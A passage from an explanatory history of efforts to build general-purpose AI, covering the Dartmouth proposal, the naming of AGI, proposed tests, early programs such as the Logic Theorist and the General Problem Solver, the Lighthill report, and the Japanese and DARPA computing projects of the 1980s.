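# The attempt to build general-purpose artificial intelligence: its history, and why it was so hard

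## What did researchers mean by "real AI"?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary in how much they require. Around 2000, some of the researchers who wanted to build it called it "real AI". They needed a separate name because most of what was then called "AI" was narrow. A chess program or a speech recognizer, for example, could do only its one job unless somebody rebuilt or retrained it.

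Researchers, governments and companies pursued breadth from the 1950s on, long before these names were coined, but for about sixty years their projects fell well short. The large language models of the 2020s were the first programs to show real breadth, and they came from an approach that most of the earlier projects had not used.

### The goal in 1955

On 31 August 1955, four researchers proposed a two-month study for ten people at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the following summer. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had developed the statistical theory of information. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. It started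 from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The four wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

The researchers expected that a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in one summer. This was very optimistic, though it was not a promise to solve intelligence in that time. They granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the world then had only a handful of digital computers, none with more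 than a few tens of kilobytes of memory. In every later attempt, researchers also faced the question of whether they needed better programs or far bigger machines.

Brooks also notes that the proposal doesn't define intelligence. Within months Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, later two of the field's leading figures, had adopted the new phrase for their own work, also without defining it. So "artificial intelligence" began as the name of a goal, and people were the only working example of what researchers hoped to build.

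### One skill and many

A coffee machine reliably makes coffee in the one spot where it stands, but a visitor to a strange house can find the machine, work out what the buttons do and look for the coffee in the cupboards. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build a robot that could do this, and AGI researchers later turned the prediction into a test, as *What is AGI?* (2013) recounts in an account from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. The visitor relies on transfer, which means using what one learned on one task, or in one kitchen, to do better on another.

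*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses chess to illustrate the same contrast. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it.

Adding more skills does not obviously make a narrow system general. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs of its day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most, with no particular way to learn new ones. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss (2002) distinguishes general systems by their ability to acquire skills, however few they start with. He admits that, other things being equal, Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose patients. Anyone who needs one job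 done well therefore has a good reason to choose a narrow system.

In one sense, computers were general from the beginning. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) explained that one digital computer with enough memory and speed can do the work of any other, so nobody needs to design a new machine for each kind of calculation. But a person still has to write a new program each time. Researchers who wanted general intelligence wanted the machine to take over most of that programming.

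### Symbols, neurons and search

The problems that McCarthy and colleagues listed include early forms of three techniques that recur throughout the history.

Symbolic AI works on explicit statements and rules that people can read and usually write. Given "every dog is an animal" and "Rex is a dog", a program applies a rule of inference and adds "Rex is an animal". The four proposers speculated that much of human thought works this way, by manipulating words according to rules. But somebody has to supply the statements, including common-sense knowledge that nearly everyone has and few write down, such as that people are smaller than houses. Such programs tend to be brittle, meaning that they fail badly when their statements don't cover a case, even one only slightly outside those their builders had in mind.

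Many numerical weights determine what a neural network does. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these weights by gradually adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on example data. The proposal described a crude ancestor, "neuron nets", and reported partial results and a need for more theory. Much later, scaling became the main way to improve neural networks, which meant increasing the model's size, training data and computation together.

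Search means trying possible answers until one passes a check. This works reliably for small problems, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step offers ten choices, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and ten billion of ten steps. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion, and the usual defense is heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to choose what to try first. According to Brooks, search through branching trees of moves originated in early game-playing programs and then became central to almost all the other early experiments.

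### How "AI" came to mean narrow work

Equipment is part of the explanation. In the early 1960s, a researcher who wanted a computer to see had to photograph a scene on film, make a print, attach it to a rotating drum and scan it past a single light sensor. So people chose problems that fitted a keyboard and a printer: games, symbolic algebra, theorem proving and arithmetic problems in typed English. For decades the main test bed was "blocks world", a simulated table with blocks that a program could reason about or move. Brooks insists that nobody had entered the field to stack blocks. Researchers thought they could use blocks world to make progress on problems that would matter for human-level intelligence.

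Planning, vision, language and robotics then grew into separate fields with their own specialists, and many groups split off to form their own journals and conferences, until nobody could keep up with the whole of AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Pei Wang adds that the difficulty of the original goal helped push mainstream AI toward special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s.

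Researchers disagreed about whether the field had abandoned its goal of general intelligence. Brooks wrote in 2018 that all AI researchers ultimately wanted general intelligence, and that a small group calling itself "AGI" had misled journalists into thinking the effort was new. Voss had heard much the same in 2002 from newcomers, who assumed that everyone in AI was working on general intelligence. To Voss, this showed how badly people misunderstood the subject, since very little research tried to find out what general intelligence requires.

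These claims are compatible. Brooks is describing researchers' motives and Voss their daily work, and Brooks concedes that the results were often narrow. There is also some evidence that researchers had come to hide these motives. Ben Goertzel, who organized a first AGI workshop with Bruce Klein in 2006, told Luke Muehlhauser in an interview that the event revealed many AI researchers who had AGI ambitions, and even projects, but kept quiet about them for fear of harming their reputations.

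### Strong, human-level, real, general

People who kept the first goal therefore needed another name for it. One was "human-level AI", which McCarthy and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson both used when writing about the subject. The term is clear, although a machine is unlikely to be at the human level in everything at once.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred "strong AI". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, gives two reasons for avoiding that term. It implies that all other AI is "weak", which seems a poor description of Deep Blue. It also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the thesis, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind and not just behave as if it had one. That thesis has little to do with breadth, since a machine could do every job in the economy and we still wouldn't know whether it had a mind. "Real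 AI" invites the same confusion, but the people who used the phrase meant AI with a broad range of abilities.

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, made the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" in a discussion of arms races in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), but the phrase did not catch on. Gubrud used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. Gubrud added that these systems need not be conscious.

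The term came up again, independently, around 2002. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative, because narrow AI is also real AI in its own way. Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel at a company named Webmind and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but had nothing better. For a while the book carried both names. In the chapter that Voss put online in August 2002, the forthcoming book is called *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. It was published under Legg's title, in 2005 by Goertzel's recollection and in 2006 by Wang's.

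Wang writes that many in the small community that formed around the book saw AGI as simply the original AI with a G added. He and Goertzel used "general" to mean that a machine has the potential to solve a problem in any domain, given the right experience, not that it can already solve every problem.

### When would the goal be met?

For a time one hard task looked like enough. Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, though they worried that some trick might do it, as the wheel does the work of a leg without resembling one. MIRI quotes both remarks, and the worry turned out to be the better guide. Three broader proposals have lasted longer. (More definitions followed in the 2020s, from 2023 at the latest, once there were language models to try them on.)

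Turing proposed the oldest test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and has to decide which is which. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing predicted that by about 2000 a machine would fool the average interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning.

A machine could pass Turing's test and still be unable to make coffee. Turing left out bodily skills on purpose, to separate intellectual from physical abilities. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) summarizes the case of critics who thought the test too tied to language and too detached from the physical world. A machine can also fail by being too good at something. In Turing's own sample dialogue, the answer to a sum takes about thirty seconds and is wrong (105621 instead of 105721). Turing raised the general objection that a machine might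 think in a way quite unlike a person's. He called it very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. The test also depends on judges, who can be wrong. Legg and Hutter mention a human whom judges took for a machine, one of them explaining that no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

In 2005, Nilsson proposed testing programs on whether they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do, rather than on conversation. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes Nilsson's suggestion that the fraction of these jobs that programs could do could measure progress. Nilsson's lecture slides give examples such as convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, and computer programmer. A job counts if a program is able to automate it, even if no employer does so, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway.

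This test comes much closer to what most people care about. MIRI favored it but noted that probably no single human could pass it for a long list of jobs, so passing requires more than human-level ability. In another respect the test may be too easy, because a thousand separate programs, each engineered over years for one occupation, could pass it together even if none of them could learn another occupation. It also leaves out anything people do without pay.

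Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without referring to humans or jobs. Their definition is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts, observes the result and receives a reward. One of their toy environments is a game of guessing how many heads two tossed coins will show. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, but a good agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess. Legg and Hutter score an agent by a weighted average of its expected total reward in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Simpler environments count for more, because each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight.

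The definition captures breadth better than the other two, but it is close to useless as a test. No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so nobody can calculate the score, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes that the measure cannot evaluate real agents directly. The weighting is also awkward, because an ordinary house with a kitchen would take a very long program to describe, so skill there would add almost nothing to the score. There is no pass mark that corresponds to a person. The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses, so the top score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer can run. Legg and Hutter defend that choice by arguing that we do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. That is reasonable as philosophy, but limited computation is a large part of the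 problem for anyone trying to build such a machine.

The main attempts, and the narrower successes that people took for steps toward the goal, run roughly as follows:

- Late 1950s: Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw write the General Problem Solver, a program meant to apply one method of heuristic search to many kinds of problem.
- 1982: Japan's government launches the Fifth Generation computer project, and the United States follows a year later with its Strategic Computing program.
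- Early 1980s: John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom begin Soar, a cognitive architecture, meaning a fixed design of memory, control and learning that should support every mental task.
- 1984: Douglas Lenat starts Cyc, an effort to write down common sense by hand.
- Late 1990s to 2001: Webmind tries to pay for general AI by selling products.
- 1997 to 2016: Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go.
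- 2018 onward: OpenAI trains its GPT series of language models at growing scale.

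## What could the first general-purpose programs do, and what stopped them?

### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Simon and Shaw built a narrow program before they tried to build a general one. Newell and Shaw worked for the RAND Corporation, a think tank that did research for the US Air Force, and Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), Newell began with chess in 1955 but could not fit a working system into the computer memory then available, so the three looked for a simpler problem. They tried geometry, gave it up, and settled on the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". One reason was that Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic.

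Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw's program, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs of the theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. It used heuristic search to choose among a few ways of transforming the problem. One was to swap the theorem for an easier target. If the program had to prove B and already had a theorem "A implies B", it could try to prove A.

Simon worked through the procedure by hand on 15 December 1955. On 9 August 1956 the program produced what Laird and Rosenbloom call the first mechanical proof of a theorem, proving theorem 2.01, which states that if a statement implies its own negation, it is false. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the one in the book. Newell, Shaw and Simon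 wrote up their results and listed the Logic Theorist as a co-author. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected the article, evidently because of that listing, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*.

Everything in the Logic Theorist was specific to this kind of logic, so another subject would have needed another program. It also didn't work much like a person. Newell and Simon recorded people thinking aloud over similar exercises. These people kept comparing the expression they had with the one they wanted, and picked a rule that would remove the difference. Newell and Simon built their next program around this habit.

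### Means-ends analysis

Newell, Shaw and Simon started work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. They meant it both to solve many kinds of problems and to serve as a theory of how people solve them. Newell later called it the first program with "pretensions to generality", because it separated its problem-solving procedure from the description of any particular task.

The procedure, means-ends analysis, deals in states (possible situations) and operators (actions that turn one state into another). It runs as follows:

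1. Compare the current state with the goal. If they match, stop.
2. If they don't, pick the most important difference between them.
3. Look in a table for an operator that reduces that kind of difference.
4. If the operator works in the current state, apply it and go back to step 1.
5. If it doesn't, set a subgoal of reaching a state in which it does work, and run the whole procedure on the subgoal.

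Laird and Rosenbloom give the example of someone in Pittsburgh who has to get to an office in Menlo Park, California. The most important difference is the distance, more than 2,000 miles, and the operator for reducing it is a commercial flight. But the person isn't at an airport and has no ticket, so getting to the airport and buying a ticket become subgoals. The airport is much closer than California, so the operator listed in the table for that distance might be a car or a bus. The process continues down to steps as small as walking to the door.

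The missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, one of the first tasks GPS could handle, is harder for the procedure. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. On either bank, the cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber, but a bank with only cannibals is allowed.

At the start all six people are on the wrong bank, and the operator for reducing that difference is a boat trip. Suppose two cannibals cross. The four people still on the wrong bank need another trip, but the boat is on the far side. Bringing it back becomes a subgoal, and one cannibal rows it back. Two cannibals cross again, one returns, and then two missionaries cross. That leaves one missionary and one cannibal on the starting bank, with two of each on the far bank.

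At this point, the only legal trip that doesn't undo the last one takes both a missionary and a cannibal back, which puts four people on the wrong bank again. A program that accepted only moves toward the goal would be stuck. Means-ends analysis can get through, because the return trip serves the subgoal of bringing the boat back. But that subgoal doesn't determine who should row, so the program has to try different passengers and check whether each choice is legal. Five more trips solve the puzzle, for eleven in all.

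Newell and Simon wanted to imitate people's mistakes as well as solve the puzzle. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes volunteers who moved physical pieces across a drawing of the river. They often forgot every position except the first, the current one and the one just before it. They also tended to check for danger only on one fixed bank, such as the left, and on the bank the boat was heading for. When these were the same bank, they could miss a disaster on the other one. Newell wrote the program so that it could run with the same incomplete check.

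People were more flexible than GPS in other ways. They would outline a plan without the details, then go back and fill them in. Newell and Simon added a version of this in a program named Planning GPS, but it never matched the way people switched back and forth between outline and detail. GPS also tended to go deeper and deeper into one subgoal, because the routine working on it had no information about the wider problem.

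### What people still had to write by hand

The version of the General Problem Solver that Newell documented in 1963 included two complete tasks, logic exercises and the missionaries puzzle. The general core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic part another 2,100 and the puzzle 900. So a large part of the program was specific to these two tasks, and people had written all of that part themselves.

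Newell worked out what it would take to add a third task, proving identities in trigonometry. Somebody would have to supply:

- the operators, such as sin²x + cos²x = 1, each entered twice because GPS could not use a rule in both directions
- the kinds of difference that can exist between two expressions, their order of importance, and a routine to detect them
- the table that links each difference to useful operators
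- routines to translate ordinary notation into the program's internal format, and to print the results
- a routine for simplifications such as adding zero or multiplying by one, which had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version
- a way to represent numbers and do arithmetic.

Newell warned that adapting GPS to a new subject required intimate knowledge of its inner workings, and that the first attempt was sure to contain a few conceptual errors. His example, trigonometry, was an easy case, chosen because it is so similar to logic. Chess would have been much harder to fit to the program's methods.

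I/O routines are just tedious, and later programmers could have automated much of that work. The deeper trouble is that a person had to decide what the problem *was*. In the river puzzle, somebody had already worked out that only the number of people on each bank and the position of the boat matter, and that the weather, the current and the strength of the rowers don't. Laird and Rosenbloom regard this kind of choice as a key insight in solving any problem, and GPS never addressed it. (It became one of the concerns of Soar, the later system that Newell built with the two of them.)

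Newell and the doctoral student George Ernst addressed part of this difficulty in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967). They reworked GPS to accept many more kinds of problem, and their 1969 book covers eleven, including the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration, measuring water with jugs and parsing simple sentences. But the reworked program could no longer solve many of the logic problems that the earlier version had solved, and people still had to formulate every task for it.

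### Why a faster computer was not enough

GPS quickly outgrew its first computer, which had 4,096 words of memory, so its builders moved it to IBM machines with about eight times as much. Roughly 16,000 words of that were working space. Each goal took 100 to 150 words, so the space could hold at most about 160 goals, even with nothing else in it. When it filled up, the program had to start moving goals to slower storage.

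Bigger machines would have helped, but the combinatorial explosion limited how much. If each step offers ten choices, a computer that checks a million sequences per second needs about three million years to check every twenty-step sequence. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time.

A search with n choices at each of k steps has n^k branches. Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), argues that the way to keep a search manageable is to reduce n. To solve the equation Ax + B = Cx + D, you could guess values of x and test them. Or you could notice an unwanted Cx on the right and subtract it, notice an unwanted B on the left and subtract that, and then divide. The second method has only one sensible move at each step, so the search never branches. Chess still requires some search, but programs of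 the time examined up to a million branches to choose a move, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred.

Newell and Simon's explanation was that grandmasters recognize something like 50,000 patterns, each of which suggests what to do. This is awkward for the idea behind GPS. Newell and Simon classed means-ends analysis as a "weak method", for situations where a program lacks the knowledge to go straight to the answer. Because it relies on so few assumptions about the task, it can be used almost anywhere but can't prune the search very much. Matching an expert would probably take a very large store of knowledge about the expert's subject, which a general procedure doesn't supply.

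They also thought the evidence suggested that brute-force search was an unpromising way to play good chess. This turned out to be too pessimistic about chess, though not about problems in general.

### Two other routes

McCarthy had proposed a different kind of general program, the Advice Taker, in the late 1950s. GPS's ability to handle a task depended on routines and tables that only a programmer could change. McCarthy wanted people to be able to improve a program just by telling it things in sentences of formal logic, from which it would deduce what to do.

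McCarthy's example was a trip to the airport. Suppose you are at your desk, your desk and your car are at home, and your home and the airport are in the same county. Given general rules about where people can walk and drive, the program should deduce that you can get to the airport by walking to the car and driving. To teach it about buses, a programmer would add sentences about them.

This is an attractive idea, and it focuses on the missing knowledge. But the example works partly because McCarthy had picked out the few facts that mattered. A program with a million facts would have to find the relevant ones itself, among a huge number of true but useless deductions. Somebody would also have to supply the million facts. McCarthy never completed the Advice Taker, and in 1980 his group at Stanford still listed "non-trivial advice taking" among the things it wanted to investigate.

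Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, took nearly the opposite approach around 1970 with SHRDLU, a program that conversed in typed English about a blocks world. It carried out commands to stack blocks, queried commands that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about the table's present and past states. It did this by combining an analysis of each sentence with stored information about the table. For example, "put the pyramid on the block in the box" can mean to put the pyramid that is on the block into the box, or to put the pyramid onto the block that is in the box. A program can choose between these readings by checking whether a pyramid is on a block or a block is in the box.

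This was far better than earlier attempts at using language, and some researchers who had given up on a unified science of AI became optimistic again. The most careful contemporary assessment came from a skeptic, the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, in the survey that opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill called Winograd's thesis exceptionally good, but noted that it had taken a large computer and very sophisticated programming just to manage a slow conversation about a tabletop. The table was also small enough for the program to resolve ambiguities by ordinary theorem proving. In a wider world, a program would have to store far more facts and check many more combinations. Winograd had shown how much a program can do with language when it has nearly complete knowledge of its subject, but not how to get such knowledge for a larger subject.

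### Simon's forecasts

In a 1957 talk, published in 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work that a man can do. *The Lighthill Report 1973*, an online history, recounts that Minsky predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

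By 1968 no computer had come close to meeting the forecasts for chess or mathematics. In 1972 Lighthill judged that the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs in English county clubs, and masters beat them easily. Deep Blue met the chess forecast about thirty years late. The forecast about psychology did best. Newell and Simon reported in 1976 that theories of the mind as an information processor led the field, though they had predicted more than that.

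The 1965 forecast had completely failed by the end of its twenty years. About halfway through that period, Newell and Simon themselves counted only a few programs that performed at a professional level. The best known were Arthur Samuel's checkers program and DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Programs played chess and solved many puzzles as well as competent amateurs. They were nowhere near human level at recognizing scenes, understanding speech or moving a robot around a real room.

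The optimism had some basis. In about two years the same small team had gone from a hand-simulated logic program to one that kept its problem-solving method separate from the task. But each new task required a good deal of human thought before the program could start, and the forecasts seem to have left that out. If a short description of each task had been enough, progress might well have continued at the same rate.

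### Dreyfus and the chess game

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at MIT, attacked the whole enterprise in a 1965 RAND paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and later in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Dreyfus observed that work on games, translation and problem solving had succeeded quickly on simple cases and then stalled. Dreyfus argued that it stalled because people separate the essential from the inessential before they start to calculate, rather than sorting through a list of possibilities, and nobody had any idea how to program that. A chess player, for example, is dimly aware of the whole board and zeroes in on the part that matters.

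This was a very good criticism of GPS, whose programmers did exactly that part of the work, but a much weaker argument about all possible computers. Though nobody in 1965 could write rules for seeing what matters, that doesn't show that no program could ever acquire the ability, for instance by learning it.

AI researchers mostly responded to Dreyfus with scorn. In 1968, Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a memo collecting what he took to be Dreyfus's fallacies, including an argument that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. The most famous reply was a chess game. Dreyfus had mocked an early program that lost to a ten-year-old, and in 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. This was a fair answer to his mockery but did little to answer his argument, because Mac Hack could only play chess.

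### The Lighthill report

Lighthill's criticism did more practical damage. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded most university research on AI, was receiving more and more applications in the field and wanted an independent opinion. It chose Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician from outside the field. He spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972.

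Lighthill approved of automation for definite practical purposes and of computer modeling of the brain and nervous system. He criticized the work that was supposed to connect the two, which the survey labels "building robots". This included hand-eye machines, but also programs such as Winograd's and general problem solvers that worked on puzzles and games.

The survey identifies one general cause of the field's disappointments, the failure to recognize the implications of the combinatorial explosion. Programs had succeeded only when people built in extensive knowledge of one subject. DENDRAL, for example, depended on an extremely careful study of how chemical structures relate to measurements. Chess programs relied on human experience to evaluate positions and contributed mostly speed. Meanwhile, engineers had built an automatic aircraft landing system that outperformed human pilots, without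 any help from AI. A general-purpose program, the field's long-term goal, seemed "as remote as ever".

Lighthill's charge about the combinatorial explosion is unfair to Newell and Simon, who had used rules of thumb since 1955 because exhaustive search was hopeless. But they underestimated how much knowledge of each subject those rules would need to contain. Lighthill was right about that, and Newell and Simon said much the same in their 1976 lecture.

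Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote a reply that the Council printed with the survey. He argued that the "robot" category was basic research with its own aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behavior and what principles they share. He thought such work shouldn't be judged only by what it contributes to factories or neuroscience, and he doubted that either kind of applied work could flourish without it. I think this is the strongest of the replies, since a science can have a sensible goal and still be far from reaching it.

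In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy complained that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and named many authors without citing specific papers. This is a reasonable objection to Lighthill's method, but it does not refute his main findings. McCarthy also joined Donald Michie of Edinburgh and Richard Gregory in a televised debate against Lighthill at the Royal Institution in June 1973.

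The two sides disagreed less about the results so far than about what to expect next. Newell and Simon saw slow but steady progress, held back mainly by modest resources, and no sign yet of a limit. Lighthill expected the field to split up over the next twenty-five years, with each successful part joining the subject it served. He also reported that people who studied the work generally believed highly general systems would not arrive in the twentieth century. That prediction proved much more accurate than Simon's. The field also became more specialized, and Newell's *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983) describes it as advancing largely by tackling one task after another. But Lighthill was wrong to judge the recognition of handwritten characters completely out of reach, since machines were reading handwritten checks before the century ended.

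In Britain, the report badly damaged confidence in AI among academics and at the Council itself for almost a decade. Research continued, but no one tried to start another major program until a review meeting in September 1982, whose findings fed into the government's Alvey Programme.

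## Why did large government projects not produce it?

In their 1976 lecture, Newell and Simon argued that an expert's skill depends on a large store of specific knowledge. By the early 1980s companies were making money from programs that relied on such knowledge, and governments started paying for much more ambitious ones. Japan, the United States and, much later, the European Union each ran a ten-year project that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. None produced a machine with general intelligence, though all three produced other useful things.

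### Expert systems

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules, and applies it to new cases. A very simple medical one might contain two rules:

- If the patient has reddish-brown spots on the body, suspect measles.
- If you suspect measles and the patient has had no vaccine, order a blood test.

Given an unvaccinated patient with spots, the program applies the first rule, adds "suspect measles" to its facts, and can then apply the second. It can also work backward, starting from a possible diagnosis and asking the user whether the rules' conditions hold. The part that applies the rules, called the inference engine, doesn't depend on the subject. As with the General Problem Solver, people have to write nearly everything specific to the subject.

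Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, led much of this work at Stanford. As Roland and Shiman recount in *Strategic Computing* (2002), Feigenbaum concluded from DENDRAL, the chemistry program, that success depended mainly on the amount and quality of the expert knowledge in a program. Businesses soon found uses for the idea. In 1980 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University delivered XCON to Digital Equipment Corporation, which used it to help configure computers for each customer's order. By the mid-1980s the company estimated that XCON was saving it $40 million a year.

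Writing the rules took a long time. MYCIN, a program for medical diagnosis, needed about twenty person-years of work for 475 rules, or roughly one rule per person every two weeks. And the result was brittle. Douglas Lenat liked to tell of a program that diagnosed his rusty Chevrolet with measles, a story that Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) repeats. It's easy to see how this could happen with the two rules above. Rust makes reddish-brown spots on the body of a car, and neither rule requires the patient to be alive, because no doctor would think of mentioning it. XCON was much less exposed to this sort of mistake, since all its orders were for Digital's computers. (In 1984 Lenat joined the research consortium MCC, the first sponsor of Cyc, to work on the missing common sense.)

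### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 and set up a new institute, ICOT, to run it. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) over ten years and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

The engineers committed to parallel logic programming. In logic programming, a programmer states facts and rules, and the computer deduces the answers in steps called inferences. The engineers wanted many processors to make inferences at the same time, so they designed new programming languages and special computers to run them.

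This part of the project went well. The specialists who evaluated it in 1992 were impressed. One *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* credits the parallel machine with 100 million inferences per second and ranks the work with the best in the world. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could serve as one efficient framework for designing both machines and software. But these evaluators were hardly neutral about the method. Evan Tick, for example, worked on parallel logic programming and had spent a year at ICOT.

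Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) says most foreign researchers thought the project's main failure was its lack of commercially competitive hardware. ICOT's special machines had to compete with ordinary microprocessors, which were getting faster every year. Tick thought the press was judging the project mostly on this point.

That is a reasonable way to judge an industrial policy, but it is of little use for judging progress toward general intelligence. The more serious problem for that goal was that faster deduction would not have supplied what programs lacked. The program that diagnosed the Chevrolet with measles would make the same mistake on a faster machine. And because of the combinatorial explosion, the extra speed would not have let programs search much further ahead.

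It is harder to say how much the project had promised. Kurozumi's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project, outline of plan and results* (1991) gives the objective as developing new computer technologies, especially for parallel processing and inference, to support "knowledge information processing systems". The project largely met that objective, but Kurozumi was writing near the end, when the results were mostly known, so this description is weak evidence of what people hoped for in 1982. People abroad certainly expected more. Many Americans saw the project as a threat to their country's lead in computing, but Roland and Shiman judge that the US lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew over the following decade.

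Tick thought the people were the most valuable result and that observers had overlooked them. ICOT brought together engineers from rival companies, gave them e-mail and contact with foreign researchers, and encouraged them to publish, all of which was unusual in Japanese corporate research at the time. An unusually large share of the engineers earned doctorates, and several became professors.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

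The American response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the main funder of AI research in the 1960s and 1970s. Between 1983 and 1993 it spent an extra $1 billion on computer chips, new kinds of computers and AI software, which together were supposed to produce machine intelligence. In this case the agency itself made the extravagant promises. Roland and Shiman describe the intended machines as running ten billion instructions per second "to see, hear, speak, and think like a human".

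Two DARPA officials shaped the plan and never really agreed about it. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to build up a broad base of technology and follow whatever worked. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that Congress and the armed services would pay only for definite products. So the program acquired three military applications:

- an autonomous land vehicle for the army
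- a pilot's associate for the air force, made of five expert systems that would plan missions, monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot
- a battle management system to help navy commanders plan operations.

Cooper expected these applications to drive the research. But DARPA started the applications at the same time as the research that was supposed to supply them, and many of the research contracts came even later. Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built the land vehicle, had to make do mostly with off-the-shelf parts.

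The vehicle was a fiberglass box on eight wheels with a video camera at the front. In its first demonstration, in May 1985, it followed about a kilometer of road at slightly under a meter per second, slower than a person walks. Its vision system had a lot of trouble with mud that trucks had carried onto the pavement, and with shadows, asphalt patches and the glitter of polished pebbles in low autumn sun. The engineers also found that no single road-following program was adequate. One assumed flat ground and failed on hills. Its replacement handled hills but not curves, and a third handled both but ran too slowly.

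In the summer of 1987, using software from Hughes, DARPA's vehicle became the first autonomous vehicle to drive cross-country on a route it had planned from a digital map and its sensors. By November it could reach 20 kilometers per hour and steer around trash cans. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) calls the project the next major advance in outdoor autonomous mobility. But the army had shown little interest, and DARPA canceled the vehicle in April 1988.

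DARPA's most direct attempt at generality was a less visible project to build a generic expert system. The software would come with all the machinery for reasoning, so that a user could load in knowledge about any subject and start work. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them per second. DARPA hoped for a system with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 per second, and in 1984 it hired two young California companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop it.

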